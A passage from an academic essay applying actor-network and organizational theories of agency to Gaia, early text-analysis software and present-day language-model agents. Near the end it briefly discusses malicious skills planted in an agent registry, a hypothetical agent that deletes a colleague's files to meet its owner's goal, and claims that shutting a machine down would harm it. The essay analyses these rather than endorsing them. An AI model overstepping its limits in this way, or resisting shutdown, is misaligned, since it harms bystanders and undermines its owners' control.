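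*Beings of technology* are harder to picture, because Latour locates the technical in a detour, not in a device. Somebody meets an obstacle, takes a detour through other materials, and leaves behind an arrangement that holds without her for a while. Drawing on a 2010 essay, Calazans (2023) argues in *Ontology of Technique in Bruno Latour’s Thought* that the mode of existence belongs to technique and the relations it sets up, not to the technical object. She also reports Latour's complaint about functions, which is that someone who says a car simply *is* a means of getting about forgets all the technical changes that made it possible to get about in one.

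In this scheme, the cellar pump's iron lasts as a stone lasts, and a technical detour gave it the shape of a pump. The pump is therefore not a being of technology in the way that a donkey is a being of reproduction. The two modes distinguish ways of lasting and do not sort the world into organisms and machines. Latour does still distinguish the living from the non-living, a distinction that generalized symmetry required analysts not to assume. But he does so within the mode of reproduction, between lineages and lines of force, and he doesn't base an account of function on it.

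### Making one's own laws

Latour took up self-production directly in 2018, in an essay with the climate scientist Timothy Lenton. *Extending the Domain of Freedom* defines freedom as autonomy, in the literal sense of obeying one's own laws. Latour and Lenton argue that older ideas of nature always put living things inside a larger frame, such as divine providence, natural selection or the laws of mechanics, which limited what living things could do. In Gaia, they say, life forms themselves create the conditions for lasting and spreading, and no order stands above the one that these life forms have produced through their dealings with one another.

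Oxygen fits the claim that life forms have made their own laws. Bacteria first released it in quantity more than two billion years ago, and most animals now suffocate without it, so they live by a rule that earlier organisms made. But no living thing had any part in setting the strength of gravity. Latour and Lenton must mean that life forms have made *some* of their laws, as they acknowledge when they write that life has modified the Earth system "only partially".

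It is also unclear whose laws these are, because Latour and Lenton sometimes credit autonomy to each life form and sometimes to all of them together. Oxygen poisons many microbes, and for them the rule came from other microbes, though life as a whole may have made it. Organizational theorists avoid this difficulty because their account of autonomy begins from a single organism.

### Neither a machine nor a body

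Lovelock often compared Gaia to devices that regulate themselves. Latour and Lenton keep the idea of a mechanism but reject that of a machine "in the traditional sense", meaning one built by an outside engineer. A spaceship's crew can call ground control when something breaks, but Latour and Lenton write that there is no Houston to turn to if the Earth's regulation fails. An outside engineer would also bring back an outside purpose, which they reject.

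For Latour and Lenton, Gaia differs from a machine in having no engineer. This is close to the organizational theorists' contrast between a body and a pump, but the resemblance is partly misleading. Latour and Lenton add that inventors know no mechanism behaves mechanistically once it is out in the world, citing Law's work on aircraft. They are criticizing a philosopher's picture of machines, which Latour had been attacking since his essay on the door closer. They do not ask whether an ordinary pump, which does have an engineer, differs in the same way from an ordinary animal.

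They reject the comparison with an organism just as firmly, for three reasons:

- *Supplies.* Animals feed on organic matter, while Gaia builds itself from inorganic matter and sunlight. Plants do that too, but a plant constantly exchanges material with its surroundings, whereas Gaia recycles nearly all of its own. Nor does it deal with other Gaias, so it has no environment except itself.
- *Interior.* An animal has an internal environment that is much the same throughout. Gaia is a patchwork. Living things make some minerals directly, others form only because life put oxygen in the air, and others owe nothing to life at all. Shylock could be sure of killing Antonio by cutting out a pound of flesh, but nobody could kill Gaia by removing a pound of life.
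- *Energy.* The Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight. The Gulf Stream alone carries nearly one petawatt of heat, and life captures only about a tenth of a petawatt, yet with this small share it has changed the atmosphere and the climate.

Only the second reason is a problem for an organizational theorist. Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure sets no minimum for energy, so a system can be closed whether it eats grass or captures sunlight. The pound of flesh matters more, because if Gaia could lose many of its parts without much effect on the rest, it is closed only loosely, or only in places. But Shylock's bargain makes this argument sound stronger than it is. A surgeon can remove a pound of fat from a man without killing him, so the effect of a loss depends on which parts are removed, and the same is true of Gaia.

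Latour and Lenton write that life has "unusual agency" compared with the non-living processes that drive the climate, because it uses its small share of energy to store and process information. This claim hardly fits generalized symmetry, since by the test in *Reassembling the Social* the Gulf Stream is as much an actor as plankton are.

### Limits without a whole

Latour wrote in the 1990s that a network has no outside, but he and Lenton later wrote that Gaia makes and shifts its own boundaries. Over time, life's influence has reached farther down into the crust and higher into the air. Life also partly sets its own limit in time, since some models suggest that without it Earth would by now have overheated as Venus did.

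Latour and Lenton then describe a second kind of boundary, which depends on the time scale the researcher is considering. Someone studying the next century of fossil-fuel burning needs to include only the air, the oceans and living things, but over longer periods she has to add the rocks. This resembles Montévil and Mossio's rule that something counts as a constraint only over a given time scale. But the researcher chooses whether to leave out the rocks, while the depth that microbes have reached in the crust doesn't depend on her. Latour and Lenton note that the second kind of boundary is different, but only the first kind supports their claim that Gaia makes its own limits.

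With the historian and philosopher of science Sébastien Dutreuil, they later set out how to find those limits. Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, in *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, give four steps:

1. Identify all the living beings on Earth.
2. Trace the chemical and material connections between them and whatever lies outside their membranes.
3. Work out which of these connections matter to whether life can persist.
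4. Count as Gaia whatever the resulting network contains.

Callon asked analysts not to sort things into kinds beforehand, but Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour start by separating the living from the non-living. They add that it would be meaningless to speak of a Gaia on Mars if Mars had no life, although researchers can study its atmosphere and climate as a system.

The cellar pump's network extended indefinitely, but the third step sets a limit on this one. The ozone layer passes the test because it forms from oxygen that organisms release and shields organisms on land from ultraviolet light. The sun fails because life depends on it but does not affect it. An organizational theorist would recognize this as a test for mutual dependence, and would class the sun with the oxygen an animal breathes. The test is the closest Latour came to organizational closure, although neither he nor his co-authors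 call it that.

Latour would not accept a whole that ranks above its parts. He and Lenton object to the old fable in which the stomach and the limbs serve one body, because in it the whole assigns roles and functions to the parts. They object equally to the liberal version, in which individuals interact and a higher order results, and they call "emergent properties" a cop-out. They say that there is one Gaia, but that Gaia is not a whole.

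Closure of constraints escapes most of this objection. A heart and lungs keep each other going without anything above them assigning their functions. Latour could therefore have kept his dislike of wholes and still said that organs have functions of their own. Instead, he and Lenton follow Margulis in stressing that animals and plants live so closely with microbes that nobody can separate a life form from its outside. That is good biology, but it leaves unclear whose laws "one's own laws" are. Although a mule has billions of bacteria in its gut, it still dies as one animal when its heart stops.

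### Stones and vacuum cleaners

The literary theorist Cary Wolfe argued in 2020 that actor-network theory is too coarse to distinguish biological from physical causation. Žukauskaitė takes up this criticism, quoting Wolfe's remark that relations among living things are far more unruly and unpredictable than those "between, say, stones or vacuum cleaners", although Latour calls all these things actants.

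Wolfe relies mainly on Stuart Kauffman, whose comparison of organisms with engines Montévil and Mossio had also used. Kauffman holds that no law of physics determines how living things will evolve. There are about 10^260 possible proteins two hundred amino acids long, so life can have produced only a tiny fraction of them, and which ones it produced has depended on its history. New functions also open possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. The swim bladder, for example, evolved from the lungs of early fish and keeps a fish at its depth, but it also gives certain worms a place to live. Wolfe adds that a living system as a whole affects what its parts do, which can't be expressed in a theory that puts all actants on one level.

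Unpredictability is the weaker half of this argument, since a stone bouncing down a rough hillside is harder to predict than a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. Kauffman's point that functions cannot be fully listed is better, but it separates biology from physics, not organisms from machines. He says himself that nobody could list every use of a screwdriver, and people found a use for the museum's door closer that its designer hadn't planned. A vacuum cleaner differs from an organism in that its work doesn't help to rebuild its own parts. To make that distinction, Wolfe needs the part of his argument that comes from autopoiesis.

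Wolfe was criticizing *Facing Gaia*, and he is right that the word "actant" does not distinguish a stone from a scallop. He is less fair to what Latour wrote about living things without using that word. A table in Latour's essay with Lenton compares a planet that has life with one that doesn't. Stable arrangements may outlast unstable ones on both, though perhaps only crudely on the lifeless planet. On the living planet alone, lasting longer gives time for new traits that help life last even longer. This is a difference in kind between the living and the non-living, and it answers part of Wolfe's criticism. But the explanation is about evolution, and the vocabulary of actants and translation does not provide it.

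### Is Latour's Gaia autopoietic?

Margulis called Gaia autopoietic, and several readers have compared Latour with her. Clarke (2017), in *Rethinking Gaia*, argues that her version already meets Latour's demand for a Gaia that is varied and coherent without being a single whole. Latour had called Gaia "the anti-system", but Clarke replies that a system need not be a whole. According to Žukauskaitė, Clarke thinks that Latour, in trying to avoid the language of systems, only recreates the description he rejects. Žukauskaitė reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Latour took "system" to mean something like a thermostat, which corrects departures from a set point, and overlooked later theories of systems that produce and change themselves.

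The texts support much of this. Latour and Lenton's Gaia has no outside designer, makes conditions for its own continuation and extends its own limits. Their picture of Gaia also matches Clarke's. In Gaian Systems, Clarke says that Gaia is itself a membrane, about twelve miles thick, rather than having one as a cell does. Latour and Lenton call it a thin biofilm, a few kilometers deep.

The texts don't support the stronger claim that Latour held an autopoietic theory without knowing it. In 1988 Varela told a meeting on Gaia that its living quality consisted in being a fully autonomous system, a network that specifies its own identity. Latour and Lenton attribute autonomy mainly to life forms and deny that Gaia is, strictly speaking, a system at all, "certainly not one system". They also reject the notion of emergence, whereas Margulis called Gaia an emergent property of organisms, the planet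 and the sun. They knew Margulis's work and cite Clarke, so ignorance of the alternative can't fully explain these differences.

Žukauskaitė prefers to bring Latour close to *sympoiesis*, the term the biologist and theorist Donna Haraway uses for production by many parties together. This fits Latour's patchwork of agents better, but it does not fit his account of boundaries. Haraway took the word from Beth Dempster, who defined sympoietic systems as ones that do not make their own boundaries, whereas Latour and Lenton say that Gaia does.

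None of these readings has Latour saying that a machine lacks something an organism has. Margulis did say so, in a 1985 letter to Lovelock that Clarke prints. She wrote that machines, like shells and beehives, can belong to autopoietic systems but can't be autopoietic alone. Her example was the two Viking landers on Mars. By her account, they were autopoietic through their connections until mission control turned them off around 1983, and the Martian surface has been wearing them down since. Latour had written something similar about airplanes and airlines. But Margulis based her judgment of the landers on their inability to renew their own parts, which Latour does not mention in his judgment of the 747.

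## How has actor-network theory been used to describe AI?

Latour wrote little about artificial intelligence, but he once helped to build a computer program based on actor-network principles. A researcher with thousands of pages of interviews and archives can read only a few of them closely, and running statistics on all of them loses the detail that makes a rich story. In *The Hume Machine*, the sociologist Geneviève Teil and Latour (1995) asked whether a computer could recover that detail by counting which words occur together. They named the machine after David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that the mind forms its ideas by associating perceptions.

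### Counting words instead of writing rules

Programmers of the time often tried to make computers intelligent by giving them rules of the form "if this, then that". Teil and Latour thought this was the wrong place to start. "P causes Q" and "P is the father of Q" seem to say more than "P occurs with Q", but they proposed that the richer terms only summarize a mass of plain associations. Their argument has five steps:

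1. Any form, such as a rule or a category, is a relationship of force.
2. A relationship of force shows itself in a trial.
3. A trial amounts to a list of changes in a network.
4. A network breaks down into a list of associations between particular actants.
5. A computer can calculate with that list.

They meant their machine for the areas between closed systems, where a historian or sociologist has no agreed rules to apply. They did not want to replace the rules that already worked within those systems, such as the theory of relativity or the calculation of sales tax.

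The method came from co-word analysis, which Callon and others had developed in the 1980s to map fields of research from the keywords of scientific papers. The prototype ran on a Macintosh. It reduced each text to keywords, recorded where each one occurred, and scored every pair from 0 (never together) to 1 (always together). Co-word analysts usually calculate the score like this:

E = C_ij² / (C_i × C_j)

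C_i and C_j are the numbers of passages that contain each word, and C_ij is the number that contain both. If "pump" occurs in 20 passages, "cellar" in 10 and both in 8, E is 8²/(20 × 10), or 0.32. E would be the same if all three numbers were ten times larger, so a close link between rare words scores as high as an equally close link between common words.

A second program compared words by their associates, the words that appeared with them. Two words counted as synonyms, within a given set of texts, to the extent that they had the same associates. Everybody at Teil and Latour's research center said "Mac". A researcher who had never heard of a Mac could work out from the surrounding words that it was a microcomputer. She would also learn that these people thought of it as *the* computer rather than one among others, which she could not learn from a dictionary.

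To form categories, the program grouped words with similar associates. It then named each group by "electing" the word whose associates best matched those of the whole group. The researcher could undo the election at any time and go back to the passages behind it. This let actor-network theorists take their categories from the people they study, even when there was too much text to sort by hand.

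Teil and Latour report that the prototype could already handle synonyms and categories to a degree. This does not show that "P causes Q" has no content beyond association. They suggest removing the verb from "the cats eat the mouse" and having the machine restore it from how "cats" and "mouse" occur. But the score for the two words is the same in either order, so it can't show who ate whom. They concede that the procedure works poorly for "eat", but expect it to do better where existing verbs, such as "cause" and "want", are too crude. They also hope for a more advanced version that would propose its own rules, but have no working model of it.

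Neural networks were another way for a computer to learn from examples without rules. In a note, Teil and Latour call them elegant and related to their own procedure, but object that somebody has to supply highly structured forms, either at the start or as the answers used to reward the network.

Engineers have since found a way around much of this, as the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency*, which describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model starts with random settings, so it may continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple". The training procedure compares this word with the next word in the text, "chess", and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, an early model, was trained this way on about 300 billion words and word fragments. The correct answers come from ordinary text, although later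 stages of training also use more structured feedback, such as people's ratings.

The Hume Machine kept its list of associations, so a researcher who doubted a category could trace it back to the texts. Latour's standard for science was a chain of steps that people can follow in both directions. The sociologist Venturini (2023) doubts that generative AI meets this standard, because its designers gave up transparency for better performance.

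### Latour on the Turing test

Venturini found only one paper that Latour devoted to AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. They discuss the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Latour asks readers to imagine a Turing test for shoveling. Anyone could tell a worker from an earth-moving machine because the machine moves tons of earth, which is what people built it to do. He likewise sees no point in a machine that merely equals a person at thinking. He also rejects the test's setup because it separates the person from the machine, as though either ever worked alone.

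Venturini applies both points to chatbots. A chatbot is recognizably not human because it answers questions on any subject in dozens of languages, which no person could do. It also depends on many people and things, including the internet users who wrote its training texts and the graphics processors that engineers adapted to run it. He concludes that the "singularity", the moment when AI breaks free of its makers, is a myth, because "nothing ever breaks free from anything". He sees more danger in the industry that has adopted AI, which makes money by capturing people's attention.

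Venturini is too quick to infer that AI is safe because it depends on its network. AI will go on needing people and power stations, but something can depend on others and still damage their interests. In Callon's study, the fishermen of St Brieuc Bay depended on the scallops and still dredged the reserve. Venturini can fairly say that a machine will not become independent of its network, but whether it could upset the plans of the rest of the network is a separate question, and Callon's study gives good reason to ask it.

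Venturini presents his essay as a thought experiment about what Latour would have said about AI, so it isn't based on observing people build or use it. He asked ChatGPT to write as Latour, and it reproduced Latour's humor fairly well, but Venturini found nothing useful in what it wrote.

### Suchman and the photocopier

In the early 1980s, at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people trying to make copies on a large photocopier with a computerized help system. The users could look at the machine, talk things over and change their minds. The help system detected only a few events, such as a closed cover or a pressed button, and inferred from these which step of a plan the users had reached. Sometimes a mistake left the copier in the same state as a correct step would have, and the system went on giving instructions for a job the users weren't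 doing.

Suchman returned to this study in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), by which time she had adopted much of actor-network theory and of feminist work on science. She accepted that agency is not a ready-made property of a person or a device, and that people and artifacts make each other what they are. But she denied that they do so in the same way, and called this difference a "dissymmetry". She wanted a description that showed how people and things are mixed while still recording who was in a position to do what.

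The photocopier example shows why she wanted both. An account of the failed copies has to include the help system, because its instructions misled the users. It also has to include the users' ability to notice that something was odd and try to work out what, while the help system had no access to most of what they said and did. This resembles Pickering's position, but Pickering distinguished people from machines by their plans. Suchman distrusted plans as an explanation of what people do, and instead distinguished people from machines by how much of the situation each can respond to.

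A chatbot can respond to far more than the help system Suchman studied, because users can tell it in ordinary words what went wrong. But it still has access only to what people type, show or connect to it. The dissymmetry she described is therefore partly a matter of degree, and designers have reduced it. Suchman was also concerned with who is responsible for an arrangement once its parts act together, and a better interface doesn't settle that question.

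### What recent writers take from the theory

Since 2025 several researchers have used actor-network theory to write about language models. Most of them offer frameworks rather than fieldwork.

In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio (2025) objects that ethicists usually judge whether a language model can be an agent by looking for certain properties in a single individual, using humans as the standard. Drawing on actor-network theory and New Materialism, a movement that treats matter as active, she examines the relations around the model instead. She distinguishes several ways in which a model is material, including the conditions of its production, the devices through which people encounter it and its effects on their bodies. Her account therefore includes workers, technology companies and the environment as well as the user.

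Actor-network theory shifts the question from whether a model is an agent to what it consists of. Unlike the first question, the second can't be answered without knowing about the people who made the model usable. Puzio also keeps the "specificities" of different agencies in view, so she is closer to Suchman than to the claim that all actors are alike. Other approaches can also bring these hidden workers into the account. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject the idea that language models are agents, describe the underpaid labor of sorting training data and supervising the models' behavior as part of what makes a model, not just background.

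In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool. He divides social interaction into exchanges between people, between people and machines, and between machines, and argues that criminologists know almost nothing about the last. He calls conduct *deviant* if it departs from expected behavior, *unlawful* if it breaks any legal rule, and *criminal* only if it breaks the criminal law. Two AI agents that manipulate an online marketplace without breaking a rule would be deviant, while agents that systematically breach privacy regulations would be acting unlawfully. The distinction is useful because deviance between machines may give early warning of more serious conduct.

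Campedelli's article is conceptual, but it draws on other researchers' experiments and on real cases of collusion between pricing algorithms. He takes from actor-network theory the principle that humans and nonhumans have equal importance for analysis. That principle can't support his claim that today's agents are completely different from older statistical programs, such as those that forecast whether a prisoner will reoffend. By Latour's test those programs were already actors, since a score could change a judge's decision. Campedelli's distinction between old and new rests on a definition from computer science, which requires an agent to be autonomous, responsive, able to interact with others and able to take the initiative.

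Campedelli also sets institutions aside to concentrate on individual machines, reasoning that institutions are roughly collections of people. Latour would have started with the institutions. If two pricing programs colluded, an actor-network theorist would ask which companies bought them, who wrote the instruction to maximize revenue, and whether anyone was watching the prices.

Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, describes how search engines, recommender systems and language models affect what people reason about by selecting and ranking information before they start to think. People don't notice this layer until it fails. Riva calls it *System 0* because it comes before the fast, intuitive thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 1 and System 2.

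He writes that generalized symmetry "establishes" that AI systems are active participants and not merely tools. Generalized symmetry is a rule about vocabulary, so it can't establish that. A better argument is that a search engine changes what people read when it reorders its results. He also contrasts AI with physical infrastructure, which he says passively transports matter or energy, but Akrich's solar kits show how much a wire or a plug can affect the people who depend on it.

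Riva's research proposal is more promising than his use of actor-network theory. He suggests that researchers let people get used to an AI system, then withdraw it and record what they can no longer do. This is a trial in Latour's sense, and it resembles how Latour works out what a door hinge does. The results could show that Riva is wrong, for instance if people reasoned just as well without the system. So far he has illustrated the idea with invented scenarios.

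*Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects* (Lungu, 2025), a literature review, calls language models "epistemic actants" but makes little use of the theory's vocabulary. Its most concrete example is food couriers who have found ways to turn delivery platforms' algorithms to their own advantage. Lungu suggests that people could similarly use chatbots in ways their makers did not plan. The couriers work around restrictions built into a technology, as the electricians in French Polynesia did when they wired a fuse around the regulator. Akrich's notion of the script would lead a researcher to ask which restrictions the designers built in and how people get round them, questions that calling the model an actant doesn't raise by itself.

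*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reaches much the same starting point without drawing on Latour. It counts language models as social actors because their answers influence what people do, and adds that this implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. It credits this criterion to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, which is odd because actors in Parsons's theory pursue ends, and the criterion leaves ends out. The paper also describes a loop in which people act on a model's answers and their behavior becomes data for training later models. Researchers could test this causal claim whether or not they call the model an actor.

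### Watching agents talk to one another

Researchers have begun fieldwork on AI agents, but using theories other than actor-network theory. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) examines Moltbook, a discussion site where only verified AI agents may post and people may only observe. The researchers grouped post titles by topic, measured the emotion and complexity of the language, and mapped which agents replied to which. The reply network was sparse, a few agents attracted much of the activity, and agents rarely replied to those who had replied to them.

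Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12 percent were active in the period that one study examined. That study found that agents attempting tasks together succeeded in 6.7 percent of cases. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers or on rented servers. Ruan judges the agents' society against a list of functions that Parsons thought every society must perform, and finds almost no institutions to govern it. He considers the theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who applied autopoiesis to society, but does not use it because it cannot accommodate agents' accountability to the people they act for.

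The Moltbook study's method is close to that of the Hume Machine, since topic modeling groups texts by the words they share. The study also shows that Teil and Latour's machine would have missed the people behind the accounts. A map of replies treats each account as one agent, but somebody set up each account, chose its model, wrote its instructions and pays for its computing. An account might become a hub with a thousand replies because its prompt is clever or because its owner has money to spend. An ethnographer following Akrich would visit the owners to find out what they had wanted, what the agent did instead and how they changed it afterward.

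### Alignment as translation

AI developers call the effort to make a system do what people intend *alignment*. Callon's four moments fit this effort quite well. A company first defines what users, regulators and the public want, for example a helpful and harmless assistant, and presents its own model as the way to get it. It then recruits people to rate the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they approve of. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this procedure and another in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to criticize and revise its own answers according to those principles.

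The raters and the writers of the constitution then stand for everybody else, as a hundred larvae stood for the scallops of the bay in Callon's study. His question of whether the many will follow the few applies here too. People in another country may not share the raters' judgments, and the model may behave differently once users ask things that nobody asked in training. The translation account makes it clear that somebody decided whose approval would count, which a purely technical description can easily leave out.

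Callon's vocabulary doesn't separate different causes of misbehavior, a weakness it also had in his Brittany study. The term *dissidence* would apply both to a user who tricks the model into breaking its rules and to a model that misbehaves unprompted. It would also apply whether the model misunderstood the request, copied a pattern in its training data or pursued an aim that training gave it by accident. Developers need to tell these three causes apart because each calls for a different remedy.

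### The organizational reply

Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 definition of agency, tested language models against it with Lola Almendros. They want to avoid both describing the models as minds or even persons, as enthusiasts do, and calling them "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine words, as detractors do. They think the second description is as misleading as the first, since a parrot is a living agent and a language model can do many things that a parrot can't.

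Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models are agents under some philosophies. If thinking is drawing conclusions from representations of the world, a system trained on vast amounts of text qualifies, because it can infer from a weather report that you should take an umbrella. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that such views define agency too broadly, since they don't distinguish an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from an event, such as being blown toward one by the wind. They then apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition.

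The models fail on *individuality* because people and other machines build and maintain them, and nothing a model does produces or repairs the model. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

Language models also fail to meet the condition of *normativity*. A model loses nothing by answering badly, whereas a bacterium that steers badly starves. Developers choose the measure of error used to train the model. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that human purposes shape the models' output, without giving the models purposes of their own. The output is *purpose-structured* because people wrote the training texts for their own purposes, and *purpose-bounded* because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable.

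One piece of their evidence has weakened. They write that a model can identify its mistakes when asked but never does so unprompted. Yet they also report that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which review their steps before answering, so such a model may well correct itself without a prompt from the user. Their argument still holds because it doesn't depend on error correction, which even a spellchecker can do without having a stake in the result.

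Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models only partly fail the test of *interactional asymmetry*. A model on its own does nothing until it is prompted, and then runs a fixed procedure until its answer is complete. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next word. Engineers have also added memory, planning, self-evaluation, access to tools, and cooperation with other models. With these additions, Barandiaran and Almendros say, a model can partly change the conditions that shape its own behavior.

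They conclude that a language model is an automaton and not an agent, because it carries out *operations* whose purpose somebody else defines, whereas an agent performs *actions*. They call it an *interlocutor automaton*, or a library that talks, because it lets people converse with an enormous stock of human writing. The person supplies part of the conversation by treating the machine as someone, much as people may rehearse an argument with an absent friend. They think Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence is backward, and that the models are closer to collective intelligence without agency.

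### Midtended agency

Saying that the model isn't an agent leaves open what happens to the person who uses it. Barandiaran and Almendros start by describing ordinary writing as two loops. In the first, a writer produces sentences through hand, keyboard, screen and eye, often without planning them. In the second, she rereads them, keeps what sounds right and changes what she didn't mean. The pen or keyboard supports both loops but doesn't generate any of the text.

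With a model built into the word processor, the page proposes text too. The software has read her earlier documents and offers the next phrase while she is still forming it. She may accept it as just what she meant, although she didn't write it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this *midtended* agency. The "mid" places it between an intention that arises inside a person and the familiar case in which she extends her thinking into a passive aid such as a notebook. The process has three marks:

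- The outside system can generate material of its own.
- It intervenes while the person is writing, composing or coding, and each responds to the other.
- The person takes the result as hers.

They allow that another human could play the outside part. Two musicians improvising would be an example. They consider it new that a machine can do this, continuously and on the basis of the person's own past work.

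An actor-network theorist might say that Law had described this in 1992, when he wrote that he would not be a sociologist without his computer and books. The notion of midtention adds a distinction between mediators like Law's books, which changed what he wrote, and tools that produce a different sentence for the writer at each pause. Callon and Law's hybrid collectif would cover both without distinguishing them.

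In the organizational account of midtended writing, unlike in the collectif, the text still serves one party's life and projects, and she can reject a suggested phrase. Midtended writing nevertheless challenges the organizational theorists' own account of an agent as the source of its actions. If the writer accepts nine suggestions in ten, she is less and less the source of the text, although she still accepts them by her own standard. Even that standard may change, since she will come to find natural whatever phrases she reads most often. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that the full consequences are hard to assess.

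### Agents that run for longer

Much of Barandiaran and Almendros's analysis concerns a chatbot that waits for a question. The OpenClaw agents that Ruan describes do more on their own, in the everyday sense. They find other agents through open registries, install skills that strangers have published, and can make payments. Barandiaran and Almendros's remarks about agents' poor planning and low test scores describe earlier systems, but their argument is not about performance.

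Longer tasks mainly affect whether a system meets the asymmetry condition. When a person sends a message every minute, the model responds mostly to her, whereas an agent that works for hours without her responds mainly to the results of its own earlier steps, such as a file it wrote or an error message from its program. Under the 2009 definition, the system must also change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other, so duration alone isn't enough. A washing machine also runs for two hours unattended. An agent that installs a skill for sending payments meets this requirement, because it can now affect a shopkeeper it could previously only write to. The 2024 verdict on asymmetry therefore needs revising for such agents.

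The full definition also requires that the change help sustain the system that makes it, and running an agent for longer doesn't meet that requirement. The agent's owner set the task, and the agent's model doesn't decay if the task fails. An agent that works on someone's tax records for a week is no closer to having its own norms than one that works for a minute.

Agents that handle money are a more serious test. Suppose an OpenClaw agent sells a translation service, receives payments in its own electronic wallet, and spends them on the rented server it runs on. If it earns too little, the server company shuts it down. The agent now helps to keep itself running, and failing at that has consequences for it. The arrangement resembles the landlady's ring of lift, title and service contract. It is arguably closed, but through contracts and a bank balance. The people who make the chips and train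 the model would hardly notice if the agent disappeared.

The memory of a long-running AI agent is harder still to judge. Under the 2009 definition, habits that sustain one another can also make an individual, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of such habits. The agent writes notes, reads them the next day and acts on them, and its actions lead to further notes, which looks something like a habit. But a habit fades when nobody exercises it, whereas a file remains on the disk until somebody deletes it. The comparison would be closer if the agent itself had to keep choosing which notes to renew and lost the others. Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out such systems, and write that a genuine digital agency may still be open for discovery.

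The verdict on asymmetry has changed, but not the one on normativity. Ordinary agents still do not meet the criterion of individuality, though the self-financing agent shows that someone could try to design one that does. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that its absence may be an intended safety feature, because a system that makes its own norms can revolt as well as accept commands.

### Whose doing, and whose goal?

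The two descriptions help with different parts of the same incident. One real case Campedelli cites is an automated shopper that bought illegal goods online. In 2014, a group of artists gave the program a weekly bitcoin allowance and let it choose items at random from a black market. It bought ecstasy tablets. The Swiss police seized the shopper but later returned it, and nobody faced charges.

An actor-network account of the case would follow the artists, the gallery that showed the purchases, the anonymous seller, the currency and the postal service to explain how a package of drugs reached an exhibition without any person having ordered it. Organizational theorists would add little to that explanation, but they could readily say that the program didn't want ecstasy. Anyone deciding whom to hold responsible needs the actor-network account to find the candidates and the organizational account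 to rule out the program.

Tracing matters more as the number of parties grows. Ruan reports that attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in the public registry that OpenClaw agents draw on. If an agent installs one of these and empties its owner's account, it is no use asking what the agent wanted. It would be useful to find out who published the skill, who ran the registry without checking it, and who gave the agent access to the account. Barandiaran and Almendros make a related argument about power. They argue that forty years ago a teenager's computer could do much of what a corporation's could, but today only a few companies can afford to train a leading model and decide what it will and won't say. They reach this conclusion by asking what the models are made of, as an actor-network theorist would.

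The organizational account is needed to assess claims made on a machine's behalf, such as the claim that switching it off would harm it. Tracing the connections of an agent and its server, as actor-network theory does, shows which people a shutdown would harm, such as the owner and her customers, but not whether it would harm the agent itself.

Neither description explains much about goals that an agent pursues but does not have in the organizational sense. Suppose that an owner tells an agent to keep her website online, and it deletes a colleague's files to free space on the server. The norm came from her, so on Barandiaran and Almendros's account the agent had no goal of its own. They grant that language models with the right extensions may already be "autonomous agents" if the term means only systems that carry out long sequences of tasks efficiently. The colleague would still like to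 know whether the agent will do the same next week. To find out, somebody would have to give it similar tasks, with other people's files in the way, and record how often it deletes them.
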